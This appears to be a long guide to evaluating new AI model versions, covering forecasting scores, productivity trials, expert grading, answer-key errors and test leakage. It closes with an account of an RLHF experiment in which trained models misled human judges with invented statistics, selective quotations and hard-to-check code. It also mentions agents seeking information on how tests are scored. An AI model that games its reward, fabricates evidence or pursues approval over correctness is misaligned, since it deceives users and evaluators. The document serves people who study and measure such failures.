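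A worse forecaster can easily get a better score by luck. Suppose two versions of a model forecast 50 unrelated events, each with an 80 percent chance of happening. The old version gives every event 80 percent, and the new version gives every event 70 percent. On average, 10 of the events will fail to happen, and with that result the old version scores better. But there is about a 19 percent chance that 13 or more will fail to happen, in which case the new version scores better. Related questions, such as several about the same election, provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

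The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with AI systems. In its latest comparison, on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a *p*-value of 0.935 for this lead, which means that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94 percent of the time. The result is no evidence that the professionals are still better, but it doesn't prove that the teams are equal.

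The earlier results show what size of difference such a comparison can detect:

| Season | Professionals' lead over the bots, in points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

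The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Nobody can tell whether they improved again by the summer, because a one-point change could easily be due to chance. Two consecutive versions of a model may differ by no more than one point.

A second comparison gave a similar result. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

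Writing and resolving the questions costs fairly little, but the wait for results can be long. Metaculus published its analysis of the spring season, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), on 2 September, and the summer results on 1 December. A company that updates its model every few months may replace a version before learning how well it forecasts. The company can shorten the wait with questions that resolve within days, but these test only short-range forecasts. It can also use past events, provided the model didn't learn the outcomes in training and can't look them up.

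A model can get a good score with unsound reasoning, so if users will rely on its explanation as well as its probability, the evaluator has to check the explanation separately.

### Measured outcomes

Companies sell many AI products as ways to get more done. An evaluator can test this claim directly by giving some people the product and measuring their work. People's own impressions can't replace this measurement, because a pleasant or confident assistant may make work feel faster than it is.

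Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial comparing how fast developers felt they worked with how fast they actually worked. Sixteen experienced open-source developers, who were paid $150 an hour, listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether AI could be used for each task, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took. Random assignment prevented the developers from saving their easiest tasks for AI.

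METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points, so they thought it had made them roughly 20 percent faster. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but felt like about 48.

Other research shows a similar but smaller gap between impressions and measurements. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies on coding assistants, found that perceived gains were the most consistently positive, while objective measures were more often neutral or negative. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of their use at Microsoft, notes that developers who accept more suggestions generally report feeling more productive. A survey of how productive people feel may therefore partly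 measure the same thing as the acceptance rate.

The first trial doesn't describe current tools. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time, the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new developers took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include no effect.

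METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and the lower pay of $50 an hour may have deterred others. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

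Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10 percent of the time on 70 of them and 80 percent on the other 30, for an average saving of 31 percent. If the developer submits only the first 70, even a perfectly randomised trial will measure a saving of only 10 percent. Randomisation makes the comparison fair for the tasks in the trial but provides no information about the tasks left out.

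Surveys are much cheaper than trials, but they again rely on people's impressions. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median estimate was that it made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, they reported a median gain of between 1.4 and 2 times, possibly because they used AI for extra tasks that were quick but not very important.

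METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. One likely reason is that they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It found public work by only two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

In November 2026, METR tried a design that avoids many of these problems. It gave every participant eight hours for the same task, making a program for fine-tuning a model run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

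This design suits an evaluator who wants to compare two versions. Nobody has to work without AI, so fewer people have a reason to refuse, and nobody can withhold the tasks that suit AI best. The program's running time is also easy to measure and doesn't depend on what the participants think of the model. But this was a pilot with one task, so the ratio of 1.8 may not apply to other work.

The time people take to finish a task isn't always independent of how persuasive the assistant is, even when a clock measures it. Suppose a developer normally spends 45 minutes writing some code and 15 minutes checking it. A new version of the assistant explains its code so convincingly that the developer skips the checks. The task now takes 45 minutes instead of 60, although the code is no better and may contain more bugs. Some developers in METR's second trial said that the quality of their finished work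 depended on whether they had used AI. An evaluator who measures time therefore needs to check the finished work too, for example with tests that the developer hasn't seen.

### When only an expert can judge

Many useful answers can't be run, formally proved or compared with a later event. A tenant may want to know whether a clause in a lease is enforceable, or a patient may need a summary of a long medical record. In such cases, the evaluator can ask experts to grade the answers.

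First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, used this method in October 2026. Thirty experts met for two days to grade five AI systems' anonymised solutions to ten problems. They judged correctness separately from writing quality and the credit given to earlier work. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven. Yet a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for their writing. A single overall mark, or a vote by readers who could not follow the proofs, would have mixed correctness with writing quality.

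Expert grading takes a lot of labor. Thirty people spent two days on at most 50 solutions. It is also less independent than a program test or Lean, because experts can be impressed by a confident argument, especially when rushed. The evaluator can reduce this risk by hiding which model version wrote each answer and having the experts work out the correct answer before they read the model's.

The table matches common kinds of task to a source of truth. A product that does several of them needs more than one.

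| Task | Source of truth | What to check separately |
|---|---|---|
| Sums and settled facts | A calculation or an original record, used as a reference answer | Correct answers in unexpected wording |
| Code with a defined purpose | Program tests that the model hasn't seen | Readability, and effects on the rest of the project |
| Proofs of a given theorem | Lean, with a statement written by the evaluator | Whether the statement matches the theorem |
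| Forecasts | The event itself, under rules fixed in advance | The reasoning, and whether the forecast influenced the event |
| Help with people's work | A randomised trial with measured results | The quality of the finished work, and which people and tasks are missing |
| Legal or medical advice, summaries and informal proofs | Experts who don't know which version wrote the answer | Whether the experts agree with one another |
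| Questions of taste or values | None, because there is no single right answer | Whether the model's answer changes to match the user's opinion |

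## Building a held-out test graded by experts

An evaluator who relies on experts should finalize most of the test before any expert sees the model's answers. For example, an expert who reads a persuasive wrong answer before writing the reference answer may repeat the mistake.

### Choosing the tasks

The tasks should come from work that people do or want the model to do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built by asking professionals in 44 occupations to turn their own work into tasks. The professionals had 14 years of experience on average, and the average task would take an expert about seven hours.

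The sample has to include requests whose answers users can't check, because approval is least informative for those. If they are rare, the evaluator can include extra ones and then weight the results by each kind's share of actual requests. Suppose users can check the answers to 80 percent of their requests. A random sample of 500 would contain only about 100 that they can't check, so the evaluator takes 250 of each kind. If the old version is right on 75 percent of the checkable requests and 50 percent of the others, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 50, or 70 percent. An unweighted average of the sample would give 62.5 percent.

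Tidying up the requests can make a test too easy. Reviewers considered 89 percent of the GDPval tasks well specified, but real users often leave out details. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to an average of 42 percent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse.

Choosing tasks because the current model fails them leaves room for later models to improve, but it can also exaggerate their improvement. OpenAI selected the examples in *HealthBench Professional*, its 2026 test of answers to clinicians, partly because they were difficult for its leading models. If an evaluator keeps only questions that the old version got wrong on one attempt, an equally good new version will probably score higher on them, because some of the old version's mistakes were bad luck. For a fair comparison, the evaluator should choose the questions without looking at either version's results.

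### Writing reference answers first

Once the tasks are fixed, experts write the reference answers, some of which can be reduced to a number. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, many with a formula as the answer. The same formula can be written in many ways, so they gave the models values to put into it and graded the resulting number.

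For open-ended tasks, experts can write a checklist. For a tenant's question about a lease, it might require the answer to say that a clause is unenforceable, explain why, and mention the deadline for a complaint. *HealthBench Professional* uses checklists that at least three doctors wrote and revised together. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 doctors wrote the original HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 conversations.

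### Hiding the version and separating correctness from tone

The evaluator should remove names and shuffle the answers, but graders may still recognize a version by its style. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, yet OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An evaluator can ask graders afterwards to guess which of the two versions wrote each answer. The blinding has failed if they are right much more than half the time.

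Graders should also record whether an answer is correct before rating its tone or layout. The GDPval experts instead chose the better piece of work overall. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the human professional in 47.6 percent of comparisons. It was especially good at layout, while GPT-5 was especially good at accuracy. The overall result can help someone choose a model for office work, but it doesn't show which model was right more often.

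It also helps to record how serious each mistake is. When other experts re-examined GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, they most often called it acceptable but weaker. They rated about 29 percent bad or worse, including roughly 3 percent that would be catastrophic in real use.

Answer length needs similar care when a model does the grading, because long answers can influence automated graders. *InclusionMed* (2026), which uses the 525 cases of *HealthBench Professional*, reports a length-adjusted score for this reason.

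### Giving graders enough time

GDPval's experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task they had not seen before, which would cost $86 at median wages. Each model produced three answers to each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each answer, for 1,980 comparisons per model. If every comparison took as long as an expert's first on a task, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. Short factual questions are much cheaper to grade.

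Even with enough time, experts can be impressed by good writing. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the exam that Poland uses to select members of its National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment. The examining committee could award up to 90 points for legal substance and 10 for language.

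The judgments looked correct at first glance, even to the committee, but on a closer reading its members found citations of laws that didn't exist and reasoning that contradicted itself. None of the models reached the pass mark of 50.

Karp and colleagues then gave the same judgments to GPT-4o, along with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis:

| Points from the committee / from GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions | Language | Total |
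|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik, a small Polish model | 0 / 28 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The model judge roughly matched the committee's ratings on language but not on law. It also ranked Claude above GPT-4.1 and rated the best and worst judgments almost equally.

Exam secrecy made blind grading impossible, so the committee knew that models had written the judgments and may have graded them too harshly. Its members said this knowledge had not influenced them because the mistakes were so obvious, but people are poor judges of their own bias. The study also covers only three judgments of one case, written by models from 2025, so it can't show how often model judges make such mistakes.

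The committee's change of mind is still a good reason not to hurry graders, and so is Wen and colleagues' finding that people with only minutes to check an answer often approve wrong ones. Graders should also be able to run code, look up sources and use a calculator. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, the doctors whose answers OpenAI compared with its model's had unlimited time and web access, and anyone grading those answers needs at least as much time and access.

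A reference answer also helps protect graders against persuasion. Without one, an expert has to solve the problem while reading an argument for a particular solution. But having the correct analysis did not stop GPT-4o from giving high marks, so the evaluator should also require graders to identify the passage that meets each checklist point.

An evaluator can test how much time and references help by giving experts answers that contain known mistakes. Suppose experts with ten minutes and no reference accept 14 of 40 wrong answers, while similar experts with a reference and no time limit accept 5 of 40. Testing experts who have only the reference or only the unlimited time would show which of the two made the difference.

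Experts also get tired, which may make them grade more harshly or more leniently. Shuffling the two versions' answers together keeps fatigue from affecting one version more than the other. The evaluator can also give experts a few answers they have already graded, to see whether their verdicts stay the same.

### Measuring agreement between graders

At least two experts should grade each answer separately, and a third should settle their disagreements. Suppose two experts grade 200 answers:

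| | Second expert: right | Second expert: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: right | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| First expert: wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 answers, or 85 percent. But they would often agree even if they gave their verdicts at random, because both mark most answers as right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

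The first expert marks 75 percent of answers as right and the second marks 70 percent. If they marked independently, they would both say "right" 0.75 × 0.70 of the time and both say "wrong" 0.25 × 0.30 of the time, for a total of 60 percent agreement by chance. Their observed agreement is 85 percent, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60), or 0.625.

The model's accuracy could be from 65 to 80 percent, depending on how the third expert decides the 30 disputed answers. The accuracies of versions A and B from the earlier example both fall in that range, so an evaluator who left the disputes unresolved might not be able to tell the versions apart.

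Experts often disagree when grading the same answer. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors on whether an answer met a criterion. Two doctors judging the same case disagreed about 22 percent of the time. Since 77 percent of verdicts were positive, chance would produce about 65 percent agreement, so the observed 78 percent gives a kappa of a little under 0.4.

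Differences between doctors explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the strictest or most lenient doctors would hardly have reduced the disagreement. The doctors mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. But these problems with the conversation explained only about 3 percent of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

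Real requests often lack context. Adding the missing facts would make grading easier but the test less realistic, so it is better to leave the request unchanged and have the reference answer explain how to handle the gap, for instance by asking for a child's weight before suggesting a dose.

Kappa also depends on how many of the graded answers are correct. Suppose two experts each give the correct verdict on 90 percent of answers and make their mistakes independently. If the model is right half the time, kappa is 0.64. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, kappa falls to 0.39, although the experts are just as good. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that grading has become worse just because kappa fell from one model version to the next.

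*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows a similar problem with KR-20, which measures the internal consistency of test scores. Zhu wrote short science answers that did or didn't contain each point on a checklist, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. KR-20 was 0.522 for a model judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts, even though the judge made mistakes. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

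Zhu recommends reporting separately how often the judge wrongly accepts points and how often it wrongly rejects them. This judge accepted 10.4 percent of the points that were missing but rejected only 0.1 percent of those that were present. Evaluators can measure experts' error rates the same way by adding answers with known mistakes to the test.

Agreement between graders can also help an evaluator decide whether a model could replace some of the experts. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), at least three people grade 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining graders. After an allowance for its lower cost, the model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people. But if all the graders accept a neat false argument, a model that also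 accepts it can still pass.

In GDPval, experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time and with an automated grader 66 percent of the time. The automated grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed with experts less often when grading work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

### Errors in the answer key

Experts also make mistakes when they write the reference answers. In *TheoPhysEval*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it could search the web. Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had got several more wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. After the physicists corrected the errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

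Such errors are common in well-known benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review 250 questions from four benchmarks that GPT-5.6 Sol had answered wrongly, according to the original graders. In 143 cases, the question or the reference answer was faulty. In another 95, the grader had failed to recognise a correct answer, and the model had made a real mistake in only the remaining 12.

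Some of the faults were simple. One reference answer gave −√2 where the correct result was 2 − √2. In another case, a program gave no credit for *P* ÷ (3√6) because the key listed √6*P* ÷ 18, which is the same quantity.

These errors can lower models' scores and also distort comparisons between them. On PHYBench, one of the four benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5 percent, a gap of 20 points. After the physicists removed faulty questions and Ansari and colleagues changed the grading method, Gemini scored 89.9 percent and GPT 90.2 percent.

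Reviewing only the answers marked wrong can inflate a model's score. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 questions, and experts find that 20 of the 40 it failed are faulty. Removing those 20 raises its score from 60 to 75 percent. But 10 of the questions it passed may also be faulty, perhaps because the model made the same mistake as the answer key. Removing those too would leave 50 correct answers out of 70, or 71 percent.

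This can't explain all of the improvement Ansari and colleagues found. Their experts checked all 50 questions in another benchmark, CMT-Benchmark, whether or not the model had passed them. After they repaired 29 and removed one, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent.

A more serious concern is that the model's responses may have swayed the reviewers. The reviewers of the 250 rejected answers saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by AI before deciding whether the key was wrong. Two people reviewed 196 of these questions and disagreed on 56, which a third review settled. They disagreed about whether the model had made a mistake in 22 of those cases, and only about whether to blame the question or the grader in the other 34. The procedure for CMT-Benchmark was safer because reviewers had to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, though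 only one person reviewed each question.

An evaluator can correct the key without letting the model's argument decide by following these rules:

1. Anyone can ask for a review. A model's answer can be the reason for a review but doesn't count as evidence.
2. Two experts who have seen neither the key nor any model's answer solve the question from the beginning.
3. The evaluator changes the key only if both experts reach the same new answer, or if a calculation or an original record settles the matter. If the experts can't settle on an answer, the evaluator removes the question for every version.
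4. The evaluator also reviews a random sample of questions that the model got right.
5. After any change, the evaluator grades every version again.

If the model and the key disagree on whether the discounted coat costs £48 or £50, the experts receive only the shopkeeper's question and work out the price themselves. They don't see the key, which may wrongly give £50, or any clever argument the model may make for £50 when the key correctly gives £48.

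### How a test stops being held out

Even a well-made test becomes less useful if its questions reach the developer. Chandra and colleagues used unpublished problems, but some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve them, so the answers could have leaked. The problems are now public, and future models may train on them. A test can also leak during use, because an evaluator who queries a model over the internet sends the questions to the company that runs it.

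An evaluator can check for leakage by writing new questions of the same kind and giving both sets to both versions. Suppose the old version scores 70 percent on each set, while the new version scores 80 percent on the old questions and 71 percent on the new ones. The new questions don't seem to be harder, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from the new version having learned the old questions.

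Choosing between candidates on the same test also makes it less reliable, even without a leak. If 20 candidates each have a 70 percent chance of answering any question correctly and make unrelated mistakes, the top scorer will get about 74 percent on a 500-question test but only about 70 percent on new questions.

Karp and colleagues may have encountered this problem. To prepare for the multiple-choice part of the Polish exam, they tried several ways of letting a model look up the law and chose the one that did best on past exams. With it, GPT-4.1 scored 88.4 percent on those exams but only 74 percent on the 2025 exam. The 2025 exam may have been harder, but a simpler method they tried afterwards scored 84 percent on the same questions. With only 50 questions, the difference between the two methods could also be due to chance.

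Models that can act on their own may also look for information about how a test is scored, as METR found in its August 2026 investigation of a group of AI agents.

The main protection is to keep the questions and answers secret and have an outside custodian run the test, as in the NIST programme. The company uses a separate test to choose between its candidate models and submits only the finalist. The custodian returns only an overall score and its margin of error, because results for individual questions would help the company tune the next version to them. After each release, the custodian replaces some of the questions and retires any that have leaked.

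Secrecy makes errors in the key harder to find. CritPt, another of the physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues examined, keeps its answers secret and reports only total scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score was 32.3 percent on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues' experts worked out their own answers to 56 of them, and by those answers the model scored 82.6 percent before anyone reworded a problem. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66 percent overall. The experts couldn't compare their answers with the official ones, and because they were allowed to use AI tools, some of their answers may share the model's mistakes. A custodian can avoid this problem by letting independent experts check the sealed key under a confidentiality agreement before the first version of the model is tested.

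## Comparing two versions on correctness and approval

To learn whether a new version is right more often or only convinces people more often, an evaluator gives the old and new versions the same held-out questions and collects two judgments of each answer. For the first, experts judge whether the answer is correct, or the evaluator checks it against a reference answer. For the second, an ordinary user decides whether to accept the answer without seeing the reference answer or knowing which version wrote it.

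The people judging the answers should have about as much knowledge and time as the product's real users. Each person should judge only one answer per question, since seeing one answer makes it easier to judge another.

Users also shouldn't learn which answers were right until the test is over. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with AI assistants that were either consistently right or consistently wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate assistant 67 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, and Jones and colleagues consider the two assistants equally persuasive. Real users often get no such feedback, so a test that provided it would make them look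 better at spotting mistakes than they are.

Suppose an evaluator tests the old version, A and B on 300 questions, with one user judging each answer:

| | Old version | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 210 (70%) | 240 (80%) | 210 (70%) |
| Answers users accept | 225 (75%) | 240 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| Right answers users reject | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Wrong answers users accept | 36 | 24 | 51 |
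| Evaluator error | 57 of 300 (19%) | 48 of 300 (16%) | 72 of 300 (24%) |
| False approval rate | 36 of 90 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) | 51 of 90 (57%) |

Evaluator error is the share of all answers that users judge wrongly, either by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one. The false approval rate shows that B's extra approval came from users accepting 15 more of its wrong answers.

### Comparing false approval on the same questions

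The false approval rate can rise even if no answer has become more convincing. Suppose the old version makes 90 mistakes, half obvious and half subtle, and users accept 9 of the 45 obvious ones and 27 of the 45 subtle ones. Its false approval rate is 36 out of 90, or 40 percent. A new version corrects all the obvious mistakes and changes nothing else, so its rate is 27 out of 45, or 60 percent. It looks more deceptive only because the mistakes that remain are the subtle ones, which users were already more likely to accept.

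The evaluator can avoid this problem by comparing false approval only on questions that both versions got wrong. In this example, the rate on those questions is 60 percent for both. Suppose B and the old version miss the same 60 questions, and each misses another 30 that the other gets right. If users accept 34 of B's 60 shared mistakes and 24 of the old version's, the rates are still 57 and 40 percent, so B's mistakes are more convincing than the old version's.

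*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses a similar measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Participants judged answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. When a model added an explanation arguing for its answer, people accepted more right answers, so false trust fell from 47 to 44 percent. But by the paper's figures, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from about 53 to 58 percent. Each group had only 25 people, so these changes could be due to chance, but they show how the two measures can move in opposite directions.

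A user can use false trust to judge how far to rely on an answer they have accepted. The false approval rate is the better diagnostic for an evaluator, since it doesn't fall just because a version makes fewer mistakes.

### Sampling error in a paired comparison

A's ten-point gain comes from 300 questions, and another 300 would give a slightly different result. To calculate the margin of error, the evaluator needs to know how the two versions did on each question:

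| | Old version right | Old version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A right | 195 | 45 | 240 |
| Version A wrong | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 210 | 90 | 300 |

A gained 45 questions and lost 15. Score each gain as 1, each loss as −1 and every other question as 0:

- The average score is (45 − 15) ÷ 300 = 0.10, a gain of 10 points.
- The average squared score is (45 + 15) ÷ 300 = 0.20, so the variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19.
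- The standard error is √(0.19 ÷ 300) = 0.025, or about 2.5 points.
- The 95 percent margin is 1.96 standard errors, or 4.9 points.

A's gain is therefore 10 points, give or take 4.9. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation because the same questions tend to be easy or hard for different models, and comparing the models question by question removes much of this shared variation. If the evaluator had given each version a different set of 300 questions, the margin would have been 6.9 points. Reducing it to 4.9 would have taken about 585 questions for each version.

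*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that calculations like this one, which assume a bell-shaped distribution of errors, are unreliable with fewer than a few hundred questions. A simpler check uses only the 60 questions on which one version was right and the other wrong. If the versions were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the right one on any of these questions. A split at least as uneven as 45 to 15, in either direction, would happen about once in 7,400 tests.

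B got 30 questions right that the old version got wrong, and the reverse happened on another 30, so its estimated gain is zero, give or take 5.1 points. B could be a few points better or worse than the old version.

The margins of error on the users' verdicts are wider. With one verdict per answer, B's five-point gain in approval has a margin of about 6.7 points. On the 60 questions that both versions missed, the gap in false approval is 16.7 points with a margin of about 17.6, so it could be due to chance. To measure false approval well, the evaluator needs either far more than 300 questions or a set with more questions that both versions get wrong. With the second option, users should still see plenty of right answers, or they may learn to reject everything.

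### How many questions to use

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions. For right-or-wrong scores, an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5 percent significance level requires

questions = 7.85 × (share on which only one version is right − gain²) ÷ gain²

If the versions differ on a fifth of the questions, as A and the old version do, detecting a five-point gain takes about 620 questions, and detecting a three-point gain takes about 1,740.

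Asking each version the same question several times also helps, because some of the noise comes from a model's answers varying between attempts. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this variation was the larger source of noise on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The evaluator should average the attempts at each question rather than count them as separate questions. Miller advises against reducing this noise by making the model's answers less random, since that changes the model under test.

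As with forecasting questions, related items provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. If a test asks five questions about each of 60 leases, a version that misreads one lease may get all five of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for such grouping on DROP, a reading test, the standard error tripled. One user's judgments of many answers are also related, because a trusting user may accept them all.

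*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. Its own method includes a useful check that compares two sets of answers from the old version of the model. If one set appears better than the other by more than the margin of error, something is wrong with the test.

Evaluators who use a model judge to mark correctness need to correct its scores with expert labels before testing for a difference between two versions. Arawjo (2026) found in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false findings. Surprisingly, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when the judge agreed almost perfectly with people.

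### An experiment with RLHF

In 2024, Wen and colleagues compared models in this way before and after RLHF. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now obsolete, so the results are of historical interest, but the design is still a good one to copy.

For question answering, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had established the correct answer. For programming, the model wrote a solution to a problem, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

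Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preference votes from Chatbot Arena. As described earlier, they rewarded the programming model for passing each problem's two simplest tests.

They then selected 250 questions for each task. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know which version had produced an answer and never saw the same question twice. They rated their confidence that each answer was correct, and a rating above 50 percent counted as approval.

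Correctness barely changed after training, but the other measures did:

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluator error | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that both versions got wrong. To have enough of these, they drew 200 of the 250 questions from those that both versions got right or both got wrong, balancing the two groups. They then reweighted the other measures to represent the whole test. If both versions missed about 100 of the sampled questions in each setup, the margin of error on each rise in false approval is roughly 13 points. The rises were between 18 and 24 points, so chance is unlikely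 to explain them.

Error rates rose for 71 to 90 percent of participants, depending on the setup, so a few gullible participants don't explain the results either. The programmers were also no less careful with the trained model's work, since they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

### How the outputs misled people

Both question-answering models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing, while the original model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and a participant agreed because of them. It also selected real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer. Its arguments were more consistent than those of the original model, which sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, making its errors easier to notice.

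The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer functions and more complicated logic. Participants who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests. For one problem, the original model's faulty program passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's program passed 26.8 percent, yet it passed every test the participant wrote. The trained model also made fewer of the common errors that programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

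As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for true correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the reward did not improve the model's explanations, and unconvinced participants often chose "unsure", which did not count as approval. The false approval rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards. A company that judged these models by approval alone would have preferred the ones that had learned to mislead.

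### Criticism of the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code and argue that serious bugs caused much of the effect. During training, the question-answering model received only the beginning of each passage, and the reward model received none of it. Using GPT-4o, Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86 to 89 percent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The question-answering model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model could only score how convincing an argument sounded.

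They reran the setup with the general reward, giving both models the full passages. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing between two options. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, so access to the full passages made a large difference.

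Wen and colleagues replied that the reward model's limits were part of the design. They had withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to read a long article, and they say that shortening inputs is common in widely used training software. Chandna and colleagues, who published this response with a version of their critique, point out that the original paper doesn't mention these choices and presents its training as standard practice.

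The critics are right that the question-answering results are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a developer would normally give a model the text it has to answer questions about. But the bugs affected training, and the people who judged the answers had the passage and were still fooled more often. The experiment therefore shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when its reward can't detect mistakes, and that measuring correctness and false approval separately reveals this.

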